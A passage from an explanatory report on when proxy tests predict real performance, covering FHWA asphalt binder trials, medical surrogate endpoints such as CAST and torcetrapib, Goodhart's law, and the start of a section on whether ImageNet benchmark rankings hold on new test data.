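| Rubber and SBS | 81.4 | 17.9 | 8.4 | – |

Comparing binders with nearly the same old score is a good way to find out what that score doesn't measure, because if they rut very differently, something else must be responsible. But the differences in rutting must be large enough to distinguish from the variation within each lane, and here most of them were not.

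### How FHWA scored the candidates

FHWA compared seven binder measurements, including *J*nr, low shear viscosity (a binder's resistance to very slow flow) and the standard parameter. It could use only five of the seven thinner lanes, because one had two different layers of asphalt and another contained polyester fibres too large for a binder test.

The researchers compared each measurement with rut depth in the pavements and with permanent strain in the flow number test, in which a machine repeatedly compresses a cylinder of the asphalt mixture. For each comparison they calculated four statistics: Kendall's tau, the correlation coefficient *R* (which measures how closely the results follow a straight line), and the statistical significance of each. After checking the direction of the correlations separately, they ignored the signs and averaged all eight numbers into a composite score between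 0 and 1.

For the MSCR test, the calculation was as follows:

| *J*nr compared with | Significance of regression | Kendall's tau | Significance of tau | *R* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow number test | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Full-scale rutting | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Both | | | | | 0.72 |

The standard parameter had a composite score of 0.56, but its average for full-scale rutting alone was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the MSCR test. The MSCR test's higher composite score came entirely from its agreement with another laboratory test.

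FHWA included the flow number test because uneven construction affects real pavements, while in the laboratory the researchers could keep everything except the binder nearly constant. But the test is itself a proxy. FHWA had judged it the best laboratory indicator of rutting partly because its results agreed with the rutting in these same pavements, so the two halves of the score are not independent.

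The result changed when the researchers removed lane 6, the thinner terpolymer pavement, whose deep ruts they considered anomalous:

| Measurement | Composite, with lane 6 | Full-scale part, with lane 6 | Composite, without lane 6 | Full-scale part, without lane 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shear viscosity | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MSCR (*J*nr) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Standard parameter | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

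The composite score ranks the three measurements in the same order with or without one particular pavement. On full-scale evidence alone, whether the MSCR test ranks above or below the standard parameter depends on whether that pavement is included.

The composite also has four components for each comparison but only two pieces of information. With a fixed number of binders, the significance of tau follows from tau, and the significance of the regression follows from *R*. A useless test also scores above zero. Without lane 6, the standard parameter had a tau of exactly 0 for full-scale rutting but still received 0.38 for the significance of that tau. FHWA describes the composite as qualitative.

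Even that tau of 0 is unreliable. Ranking the same four binders by their rutting grades, which come from the same parameter, puts five of the six pairs in the right order. That gives a tau of 0.67, the same as for *J*nr. The air-blown and SBS binders have grades only 0.3 °C apart, so a small difference in measurement can change their order. With only four binders, an unrelated test would reach a tau of at least 0.67 by chance about one time in six.

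### Was lane 6 a bad pavement or a warning?

The terpolymer binder rutted more than any other binder in the thinner lanes and less than any other in the thicker ones. Workers had paved both terpolymer lanes on the same day with asphalt from the same production run. Nobody established the cause of the difference, but FHWA ruled out rain, later chemical changes in the polymer, and an unusually soft base. Water absorption was 2.5% in cores from lane 6, the thinner terpolymer lane, and 0.6% in cores from the thicker one. The lane 6 cores also contained more air, but another lane with a similar amount of air had not rutted as badly.

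The two terpolymer lanes performed differently, which is a fair reason to distrust lane 6, since a property of the binder alone should have affected both. But FHWA also distrusted lane 6 because this kind of terpolymer had performed well in earlier laboratory tests. That reasoning is risky in a trial meant to check laboratory tests against pavement results.

Laboratory tests on the trial's own mixtures also gave conflicting results for the terpolymer. The Federal Highway Administration (2012) reported that a French wheel-tracking machine produced ruts deeper than 20 millimetres in the terpolymer mixtures from both lanes, among the worst results. But in a test that repeatedly shears a sample, the terpolymer mixture from lane 6 resisted deformation better than any other mixture.

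The French and Hamburg wheel-tracking machines both ranked all five binders correctly in the first trial, but they did much worse in the second. Among the thinner pavements, the Hamburg machine put only 6 of 15 pairs in the right order, for a tau of −0.2, and the French machine managed 9 of 15, for a tau of 0.2. The ordinary control binder lasted longest in the Hamburg test, at about 20,000 passes, while the SBS binder lasted fewer than 9,000. The Hamburg machine runs under water, so it also measures how easily binder strips from the stone, and uneven amounts of lime may have distorted some results.

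### Binders too similar to separate the tests

The thicker lanes provided only a weak second check on the candidate tests, because their ruts differed so little that only the best and worst pavements were statistically distinguishable. Six of the seven binder measurements, including *J*nr and the standard parameter, correlated with rutting in the opposite direction from the one expected. FHWA attributed this to the small differences in rutting and did not count it against the tests.

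This problem is called restricted range. A test that separates good systems from bad ones can look useless when it is tried only on systems that perform almost equally.

FHWA used a simulation to show how much a narrow range of values can weaken a rank correlation. The researchers took 7,400 pairs of measured and predicted stiffness values for asphalt mixtures, from a model known to predict well. They drew 20,000 random samples of five pairs from the whole range and another 20,000 from a single quarter of it, then calculated Kendall's tau for each sample. Tau reached at least 0.8 in 74% of samples from the whole range, but in only 26% of those from the single quarter, where it was zero or negative in about 11%. Drawing 12 pairs instead of five from the narrow range reduced the share of zero or negative results to about 1%. With only five similar systems to compare, a good predictor can therefore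 easily appear to rank them poorly, or even in reverse.

The same lack of variety can also be read in the old test's favour. FHWA had chosen binders with practically the same rutting grade, so the old test predicted that they would rut similarly, and most did. The one binder with a clearly higher grade, the blend of rubber and SBS, rutted least. FHWA therefore concluded that |*G*\*|/sin *δ* still had value as a specification.

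That argument has some merit, but it doesn't show that the old test is as good as its rivals. Any test that gave most of these binders similar scores and ranked the rubber blend first would have passed too. The lanes also varied enough that moderate differences between binders could have gone undetected. A fairer comparison would have needed binders on which the old and new tests strongly disagreed, preferably with several lanes for each binder.

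Low shear viscosity scored highest, but the FHWA researchers preferred measurements of permanent deformation. A supplier can raise low shear viscosity with fillers or acid, which do not improve a pavement in the way that polymer does, and the researchers worried that buyers would pay for a better score without getting a better road. Among the deformation measurements, they saw an advantage in the MSCR test because it also measures how much strain the binder recovers. Their choice therefore rested partly on an understanding of how the materials work, which was reasonable given how little could be settled with the pavement data.

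### Fatigue gave a clearer answer

The binders differed much more in their resistance to cracking. In the thicker lanes, the air-blown pavement had cracked over 25% of its area after about 195,000 passes, while FHWA estimated that the SBS pavement would have needed 6.7 million. That estimate is uncertain because the SBS pavement had not cracked when loading ended.

The old fatigue score predicted cracking poorly in these lanes. The soft SBS binder had the best score, but its pavement reached 25% cracking after about 516,000 passes, compared with 1.34 million for the unmodified control. Across the five thicker pavements, the score ranked only half the pairs correctly, for a tau of 0. It did better in the thinner lanes, with a tau of 0.6 in the expected direction.

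A fatigue test can rank asphalt mixtures differently depending on whether the laboratory controls stress or strain. If a machine applies the same stress to every sample, a stiff one bends less and tends to last longer. If it applies the same strain, the stiff sample carries more stress and tends to break sooner. FHWA found that the two methods ranked the mixtures in opposite orders, and that the strain-controlled ranking matched the pavements. A stress-controlled test on binders also disagreed with the order of cracking in the thinner lanes on seven of ten pairs.

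That binder test still had a composite score of 0.69, higher than three tests with the correct sign, because the formula ignores signs. FHWA marked the result as incorrect, but someone who looked only at the composite could have preferred a test that systematically favoured the worse binder.

The most successful fatigue test pulls a notched strip of binder apart and estimates how far the tip of the notch opens before it tears. This measure, the critical tip opening displacement, ranked all five binders in the thinner lanes in the correct order and had a composite score of 0.99. An unrelated test would have a 1 in 120 chance of getting the order right, but FHWA compared nine candidates, which made it more likely that at least one would do so by chance.

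FHWA then checked the leading tests on seven binders used in an Ontario highway, after five years of ordinary traffic. Logging trucks had made the southbound side crack more than the northbound side, so the researchers compared each binder's score with this extra cracking. The size of tau for the tip opening test fell from 1.00 to 0.62 for the total length of cracks, 0.43 for their number, and 0.05 for the length of cracks running across the road. It was still the best of the tests. The runner-up from the accelerated trial had almost no relationship with cracking in Ontario, and on two of the three measures the relationship was at least partly in the wrong direction. Some decline is normal when a test that did best on one small sample is tried on another. The road also cracks in cold weather for reasons that the accelerated trial left out.

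### Laboratory support and adoption

Other laboratory evidence supported the old rutting parameter more than the full-scale trials did. In experiments on 11 binders, the parameter correlated strongly with permanent strain in mixtures under repeated shear, but only weakly with ruts made by the French wheel-tracking machine. Raising the binder's high-temperature grade from 70 to 76 significantly improved rutting resistance in both tests. There were few outliers, and the data suggested that twisting the binder much more slowly might give a better grading system.

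FHWA also reproduces data from Youtcheff and colleagues that support the same conclusion. They ran the French wheel-tracking test on mixtures made with 11 binders, eight of which contained polymer or rubber. The standard parameter ranks 39 of the 55 binder pairs in the same order as the wheel test (tau = 0.42). Measured at a lower frequency, it ranks 41 pairs in the same order (tau = 0.49). The standard parameter therefore has some ability to rank modified binders, and this comparison included more binders than either full-scale trial. But it compares one laboratory test with another, and wheel tracking performed poorly in the second full-scale trial.

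The case for *J*nr has a similar limitation, because it also rests on performance in laboratory mixture tests. In later experiments on 17 binders, seven of which also went into mixtures, *J*nr was a better guide to that performance than the old parameter for both modified and unmodified binders. Other laboratory work supported the MSCR test but advised caution when grading binders with only a little polymer.

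The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes the standards that states use, issued M 332, a purchasing specification based on the MSCR test. The older specification, M 320, uses |*G*\*|/sin *δ*. An agency using M 320 allows for heavy or slow traffic by asking for a binder with a higher temperature grade than the climate calls for. Under M 332, it can specify the real pavement temperature and require a lower *J*nr instead.

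States still had to decide whether to switch, and a national trial on a handful of binders could not show how the new specification would work with local materials and climates. Arizona's transportation department commissioned a study that included a literature review, interviews with officials in other states, and tests of binders and mixtures the state already used.

### Rubber, fibres and plastic

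The second trial also included materials that the binder tests could barely measure. One lane had a top layer made with an Arizona recipe, in which 17% of the binder was ground tyre rubber. The one-millimetre gap between the plates of a standard rheometer is too small for such coarse particles. FHWA first estimated the binder's grades from tests on fresh material. The researchers later doubled the gap and tilted the ageing oven to stop the binder running out of its bottles. The measured rutting grade was 86.4 °C, reasonably close to the estimate of 90.1 °C. But the measured fatigue grade was 11.9 °C, far below the estimate of 23.4 °C, which was about the same as the grade of ordinary binder.

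The pavement's ruts were about average, and it resisted fatigue better than any other thin lane. FHWA found that cracks started in the ordinary asphalt underneath and stopped when they reached the rubber layer. The trial could not show how much of this was due to the kind of binder, because the rubber layer also had a different arrangement of stones and a third more binder.

The blend of rubber and SBS was easier to test because the supplier had made it more uniform. Among the binders compared in the thinner lanes, it had the highest rutting grade and the shallowest ruts at 64 °C. At 19 °C it cracked sooner than the SBS binder, reaching 25% cracking after about 82,000 passes, compared with 210,000. The two rubber-modified asphalts behaved differently, and the laboratory could test only the blend in the normal way.

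A binder test would have missed the effect of polyester fibres, because FHWA added them to a mixture made with the unmodified control binder. The fibres made little difference to rutting, but the pavement containing them took about 379,000 passes to reach 25% cracking, more than any of the thinner lanes with polymer throughout. None of the three best fatigue tests on whole mixtures detected this advantage.

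The MSCR test may correctly rank binders modified with recycled polyethylene, but the pavements that FHWA used to evaluate it provide no direct evidence that it does, because none of the binders in the second trial contained ordinary polyethylene. Much plastic waste is polyethylene, the kind of polymer in Novophalt, which resisted rutting better in the first trial than its recovery in the laboratory suggested.

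## Why can a test that works on known systems fail for a new one?

A laboratory test usually detects only some of the ways a system affects the performance it is meant to predict. If all the known systems affect performance only in those ways, the test will rank them correctly. A new system may also affect performance in a way the test misses, as the polymers in modified asphalt did. Medicine has the most developed theory of this problem because doctors often judge drugs by surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for illness or death.

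### Effects that bypass the proxy

A simple causal model splits the target performance of a system, *Y*, into two parts:

$$Y = bS + u$$

Here *S* is the system's score on the proxy, and *b* is how much performance improves with each extra point. The bypassing effect, *u*, is everything the system does to the target without changing its score.

Suppose *b* is 1 and four known systems have no bypassing effect. They score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the proxy and perform at those same levels, so the proxy predicts all four exactly. A new system scores 9 but has a bypassing effect of −4, so it performs at 5 and ranks third of the five systems, although the proxy ranks it first.

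The new system led the best of the known systems by one point on the proxy, so any bypassing effect worse than −1 would have knocked it out of first place. It led the system that scored 4 by five points, so it stayed ahead of that system even with a bypassing effect of −4. A large lead on a proxy is therefore safer evidence than a small one, but we can't tell how large a lead is safe without some idea of how big the bypassing effect might be.

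That idea can't come from data on the known systems, which don't even rule out bypassing effects in those systems. If each of the four had a bypassing effect of −1, their performance would be 1, 3, 5 and 7, and it would still correlate perfectly with the proxy.

A bypassing effect can also be favourable. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes the diabetes drug Jardiance, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved because it lowered blood glucose. Results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The drug could have protected the heart in some way that had little to do with glucose. If so, a rival drug that lowered glucose equally well might not save as many lives. Jardiance may therefore not be the success for glucose as a surrogate that people often consider it.

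### Other explanations for the same result

A new system that scores 9 but performs at 5 may have a bypassing effect, or the relation between proxy and target may have changed, so that each point is worth only 5/9 as much for the new system as for the others. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives a reason this could happen in medicine. Lowering a risk factor may take a long time to produce its full benefit, and may never make up for the years when the risk was high. A patient whose blood pressure falls to 120 on a new drug may therefore remain at greater risk than someone whose pressure was always 120.

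Extrapolation could also be the cause. Nobody had tested a system that scored above 8, and the relation between score and performance may change above that point. In that case, any system that scores 9 would perform at 5, even an improved version of a known system.

Finally, the developers may have built many candidates and put forward the one with the highest score. Every score contains some error, and the highest of many is likely to contain a large error in the candidate's favour. The new system's true score may be 5.

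These explanations make different predictions, which engineers can check if they can build weaker versions of the new system or change its score in some other way.

| Explanation | Performance of weaker versions that score 5 and 7 | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing effect of −4 | 1 and 3 | Raising the new system's score by other means adds a full unit of performance per point |
| Changed relation | 2.8 and 3.9 | Raising the score by other means adds only 5/9 of a unit per point |
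| Extrapolation | 5 and 7 | A known system improved to score 9 also performs at 5 |
| Selection of a lucky score | 5 and 7 | The new system scores about 5 when someone tests it again |

The first row assumes that the weaker versions keep the whole bypassing effect. That is often false for drugs, since a smaller dose usually has smaller side effects. If the bypassing effect shrinks in proportion to the score, the weaker versions perform at 2.8 and 3.9, the same as if the relation had changed. Researchers would then have to rely on the further check, such as giving patients on the new drug an older drug that moves the surrogate.

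Running the proxy again is enough to check for a lucky score. All the other checks require measurements of target performance, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Goodhart's law

Selecting systems by their proxy scores can make those scores less predictive. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind this effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified in 2018.

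Regressional Goodhart is the problem of the lucky score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses it with a model in which a measure, *M*, is the sum of the real goal, *G*, and an independent error, *ξ*. If both follow normal distributions, the expected value of the goal for a system with a given score is

$$E(G\mid M)=\bar G+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}\,(M-\bar M)$$

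where the bars denote averages. When the goal and the error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so a system that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average. Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, but it brings less improvement than the scores suggest.

The result can be much worse if very large errors are less rare. When the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that a test measures it exactly, except that one system in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scoring and gets 20 whatever its quality. A buyer who picks the highest scorer of 10 systems will usually get one with a quality of about 9, but a buyer who picks the highest scorer of 5,000 will almost certainly get one that exploits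 the fault, with an average quality of only 5.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes systems into a range where the old relation between the proxy and quality no longer holds, which is the extrapolation problem again. Causal Goodhart occurs when people select for a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that scores written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, the model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the proxy, as when a supplier adds filler to asphalt binder to improve a viscosity reading.

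Goodhart's law is a particular concern for new systems because their developers usually know which test will be used. The systems in the original validation may have been built before anyone was trying to do well on it. Repeating the test will expose a lucky score, but detecting a system that reliably exploits a fault in the test requires a different proxy or a measurement of the target.

### Prentice's criterion

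Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint. If researchers test whether two treatments have the same effect on the surrogate, the result should also be a valid test of whether they have the same effect on the true endpoint, such as survival. To make this practical, he required the surrogate to capture the whole relation between the treatment and the true endpoint. In the notation of Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, the criterion is

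$$f(T\mid S,Z)=f(T\mid S)$$

where *T* is the true endpoint, *S* is the surrogate, *Z* is the treatment and *f* is a probability distribution. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the prediction of the outcome. The new system in the earlier example fails this criterion, because a score of 9 would mean a performance of 9 for a system like the known ones but means 5 for this one.

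Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows why the criterion is hard to satisfy. Researchers would like to judge screening programmes by how many advanced cancers occur rather than wait for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it cause almost no deaths, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of dying after an advanced diagnosis. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

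A surrogate that meets the criterion does so only for particular treatments. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking histories could be used to compare educational programmes aimed at preventing lung cancer, but would be useless for judging a preventive pill. He thought evidence for a surrogate might extend to closely related treatments, though he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea.

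The criterion is also difficult to verify, because failing to find a residual effect of treatment does not prove that there is none. Other statisticians tried to estimate the proportion of a treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse and colleagues estimated it at 134%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 195%, for two large trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with time to progression as the surrogate for survival. A value above 100% arises when the estimated effect of treatment changes sign after adjustment for the surrogate, so the quantity is not really a proportion. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

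### When a better surrogate means a worse outcome

The most dangerous failure is what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. One cause is that the treatment also harms the outcome through a route that bypasses the surrogate. But *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that even knowing that the surrogate improves the outcome on average does not rule the paradox out.

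When patients differ, a drug can improve the surrogate on average and still worsen the average outcome. Suppose a drug raises the surrogate by 3 points in half of patients and lowers it by 1 point in the rest, for an average gain of 1 point. Each point improves the outcome by 0.1 in the first group and by 1 in the second. The first group's outcome then rises by 0.3 and the second's falls by 1, so the average outcome falls by 0.35, even though the drug affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

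*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox:

- Within each treatment group, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
- Treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values in the right direction, and not just the average.
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do better than those who did not.

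The last condition rules out a harmful effect that bypasses the surrogate. As Hsiao and colleagues point out, researchers can check such conditions only in a study that measured the true outcome. To apply them to a new study, they must assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same, but that is what is in doubt.

### Predicting the result of a new trial

A surrogate endpoint can correlate well with an outcome across patients and still poorly predict whether a treatment works. Buyse argues in *Validation of surrogate endpoints using meta-analyses of individual patient data* that a good surrogate must predict the effect of treatment on the true endpoint. That effect is a change, so evidence that healthier people have better surrogate values does not show that a surrogate meets this requirement.

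Buyse and colleagues therefore measured two associations. The individual-level association describes how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree among patients, after adjustment for treatment. The trial-level association describes how closely the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *α*, is related to its effect on the outcome, *β*, across trials. Each trial is one point on a graph of *β* against *α*. If the points lie on a straight line, the trial-level *R*² is 1, and the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome exactly.

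In the simpler version of their method, the predicted effect in a new trial is

$$\hat\beta_0=\beta+\frac{d_{ab}}{d_{aa}}(\alpha_0-\alpha)$$

Here *α* and *β* are the average effects in the old trials, *α*₀ is the effect on the surrogate in the new trial, *d*aa is the variance of the surrogate effects between trials, and *d*ab is their covariance with the effects on the outcome.

Suppose the average effect in the old trials was 4 points on the surrogate and 2 on the outcome. Across trials, these effects had variances of 4 and 1.25 and a covariance of 2. The regression line has a slope of 2/4 = 0.5, and the trial-level *R*² is 2²/(4 × 1.25) = 0.8. If a new drug improves the surrogate by 6 points, its predicted effect on the outcome is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 3.

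The prediction interval has to allow for two kinds of uncertainty. Even if statisticians knew the line exactly, real effects would scatter around it with a variance of 1.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25. They also estimate the line from a limited number of trials and measure the new drug's effect on the surrogate with some error. If these errors add a variance of 0.11, the total is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The 95% prediction interval is then 3 ± 1.2, or 1.8 to 4.2.

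The same calculation gives the surrogate threshold effect. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, define it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. They introduced it because it is hard to say how high *R*² must be. In the example, the predicted effect on the true endpoint is half the effect on the surrogate. If the width of the interval stays the same, its lower end rises above zero when the drug improves the surrogate by about 2.4 points. The new drug improves it by 6 points, which is well above this threshold.

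The method assumes that the new treatment is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing known in advance gives a reason to expect a different relation between its two effects. It treats the new trial as one more draw from the distribution that produced the old trials. If the new drug has a bypassing effect of −4, its real effect on the outcome is 3 − 4 = −1, far outside the interval. Adding old trials would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Buyse and colleagues acknowledged that applying their method to a new treatment takes a "leap of faith", which rests mainly on biology.

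Their own data came from four trials with 1,194 ovarian cancer patients. They divided the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave them 50 units. The trial-level *R*² was about 0.94, and the centres in the larger trials predicted the results of the smaller trials reasonably well. In one smaller trial, the effect on the logarithm of survival time was 0.14, against a prediction of 0.17, although both figures had wide margins of error. This is good evidence for time to progression as a surrogate for survival in that setting. But every unit compared the same two combinations of chemotherapy, so the data could not be used to tell how the relation might differ for another kind of drug.

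A surrogate can also predict poorly when it seems almost identical to the outcome. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, Buyse and colleagues used patients' change in vision at six months to predict the change at one year. Across 36 centres, the *R*² was only 0.69 at the trial level and 0.48 at the individual level. They concluded that the six-month measurement was not a reliable substitute for the one-year measurement.

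Newer methods relax some of these assumptions. Hsiao and colleagues start with the relation between surrogate and outcome in an old study, generate many altered versions of it, and calculate what each would imply for a new study that measured only the surrogate. If small alterations turn a predicted benefit into harm, the surrogate is fragile. The result depends on which alterations the researchers consider plausible, so they still have to use judgement about the new treatment.

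A trial cannot show directly whether the people whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited, because no patient is both treated and untreated. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates the least that the surrogate could explain under a range of possible answers to that question. The estimate shrinks towards zero when the data are compatible with harm. The method can also adjust for a population with a different mix of patients, but it assumes that similar patients respond in the same way in both populations, so it is better suited to new patients than to new drugs.

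### Drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) revealed one of the best-known failures of a surrogate. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly, but not whether suppressing the beats would reduce the risk. The FDA had nevertheless approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed abnormal rhythms.

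*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. All had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug could suppress each patient's extra beats, so the comparison included only people for whom the surrogate had improved. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of the drugs and 743 to a placebo.

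NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

Extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart and not a cause of death, in which case *b* would be zero in the model and suppressing the beats would make no difference. But deaths more than doubled, so the drugs must also have done harm that the count of extra beats missed. The average probably didn't hide a group whose extra beats increased, because the researchers had selected patients who responded to the drugs. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the excess deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply left by the heart attack, which would mean that the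 drugs were particularly dangerous in these patients.

Doctors later extended the warning from CAST to people with many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises this because CAST had studied only a narrow, high-risk group. Even when a trial measures deaths directly, doctors need a reason to think its result applies to a different kind of patient.

### Torcetrapib

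Torcetrapib failed despite favourable results on two surrogates. The drug blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, and into particles such as LDL, the bad kind. This approach was plausible because, in population studies described in *Unravelling HDL*, people with gene variants that reduce CETP activity had higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease.

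In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers gave atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, to 15,067 patients aged 45 to 75 with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes, and added torcetrapib for about half of them. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. It also lowered LDL by nearly 25% compared with the control group. Yet major cardiovascular events became about 25% more likely. The investigators stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that torcetrapib had by then increased the share of patients with cardiovascular events by 1.2 percentage points and the share who died by 0.4 points.

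One explanation is that a new drug can have effects the test does not measure. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and stimulated the hormonal system that makes the body retain salt. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* notes that this effect does not come from blocking CETP, so other drugs of the same class need not share it. But blood pressure alone did not account for the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's trial summary, *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), reports that patients with larger increases in systolic pressure had lower mortality, and that the cause of the deaths remained uncertain.

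*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects could not have been large enough to explain the result. If the changes in HDL and LDL had saved as many lives as their usual association with mortality implied, the HDL change would have cut deaths by 75% and the LDL change by 25%. The side effects would have had to cancel both benefits and then raise deaths by 25%. The article adds these percentages, which understates how large the side effects would have had to be. Multiplying the risks shows that they would have had to increase deaths almost sevenfold.

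That is a strong argument against the idea that HDL prevents deaths and that side effects hid the benefit, but it does not explain why deaths rose. Dalcetrapib, a later CETP inhibitor, did not raise blood pressure and still failed to reduce cardiovascular mortality. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues found in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that a third drug of this class improved patients' cholesterol but did not change their risk. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo had had a cardiovascular event. Most likely, raising HDL in this way does little good, and torcetrapib also did harm by some other route.

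Measurements closer to the disease were a better guide than HDL. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial that used ultrasound to measure artery wall thickness in 900 patients with inherited high cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% but had no significant effect on the main measure of thickness over two years, and a secondary measure suggested the disease might be getting worse. Artery walls can respond to both the good and bad effects of a drug, while HDL levels reflect only one kind.

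### Why some surrogates have held up

Blood pressure has worked as a surrogate for several classes of drug. Thiazide diuretics lower it by making the kidneys excrete more salt and water, while calcium-channel blockers relax the arteries. Large trials have found that both reduce strokes. LDL cholesterol has also worked well as a surrogate, first with statins and then with some newer drugs that lower it by other means.

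This evidence is persuasive because the drugs work by different mechanisms. Drugs that lower blood pressure in different ways are likely to have different side effects, so if the relation between pressure and strokes holds across them, it probably depends on pressure itself. That makes it more reasonable to treat another blood pressure drug as exchangeable with the old ones. HDL was strongly associated with heart disease across people, but there was no record of different drugs preventing heart attacks by raising it.

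A drug with moderate side effects can still do good overall if lowering the surrogate prevents many deaths. But when the surrogate has little causal influence on the outcome, as seems true of HDL, even a small harm that acts through another pathway is enough to make the drug worse than no treatment.

A measure with a good record can still fail to predict how patients will do on a particular treatment. LDL fell in the torcetrapib trial, but patients did worse. Niacin also lowers LDL, yet *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports that adding it to statins reduced neither cardiovascular disease nor deaths in two trials. Prentice cites the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which important differences between the groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not lead to the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease.

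A few successful drug classes are also a small sample. Suppose a surrogate has worked for all five classes tested, and treat those classes as random draws from all the classes that chemists might invent. Even if the surrogate failed for 45% of all classes, it would have about a 5% chance of working for five in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five successes therefore can't rule out a high failure rate without a biological reason to expect the next class to behave like the others.

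## Do benchmark rankings of AI models carry over to new models and new data?

Benchmark rankings usually carry over to new data for familiar kinds of models. They have been wrong for at least one model trained in a new way, and many shortcuts for estimating scores fail on models stronger than the ones used to develop the shortcuts. The longest record comes from image classification, where a model names the main object in a photograph.

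### Old rankings on new photographs

During the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image classification mainly on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reused the same test images for years and kept the designs that scored well, so later models might have been fitted to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the same website and period as the originals, hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten classes.

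Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models ranked in almost the same order as before.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
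| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues summarised the relation for ImageNet with a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2$$

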